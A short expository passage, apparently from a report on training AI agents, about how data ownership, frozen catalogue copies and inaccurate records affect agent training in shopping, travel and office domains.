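Data ownership affects who can train agents this way. Alibaba and JD.com can use their own catalogues, just as DiDi and Trip.com use their own travel data. An agent that compares prices across several shops needs records from all of them, so its developer faces the same restrictions as a developer of travel-planning agents. Yang and colleagues list such comparisons, along with returns and promotions, among the tasks their benchmark doesn't fully cover.

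Fast-changing records are less of a problem, because their owner can freeze a copy for training. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, for example, use a catalogue in which prices and stock never change. Office agents edit the records as they work, so each rollout needs its own copy.

The domains also differ in how easily a record can be wrong. A Jira ticket is closed if Jira lists it as closed, and a shop normally charges the price in its catalogue. But licorice can be crunchy even if the catalogue lists it as chewy, and a museum can be closed even if the map service lists it as open.
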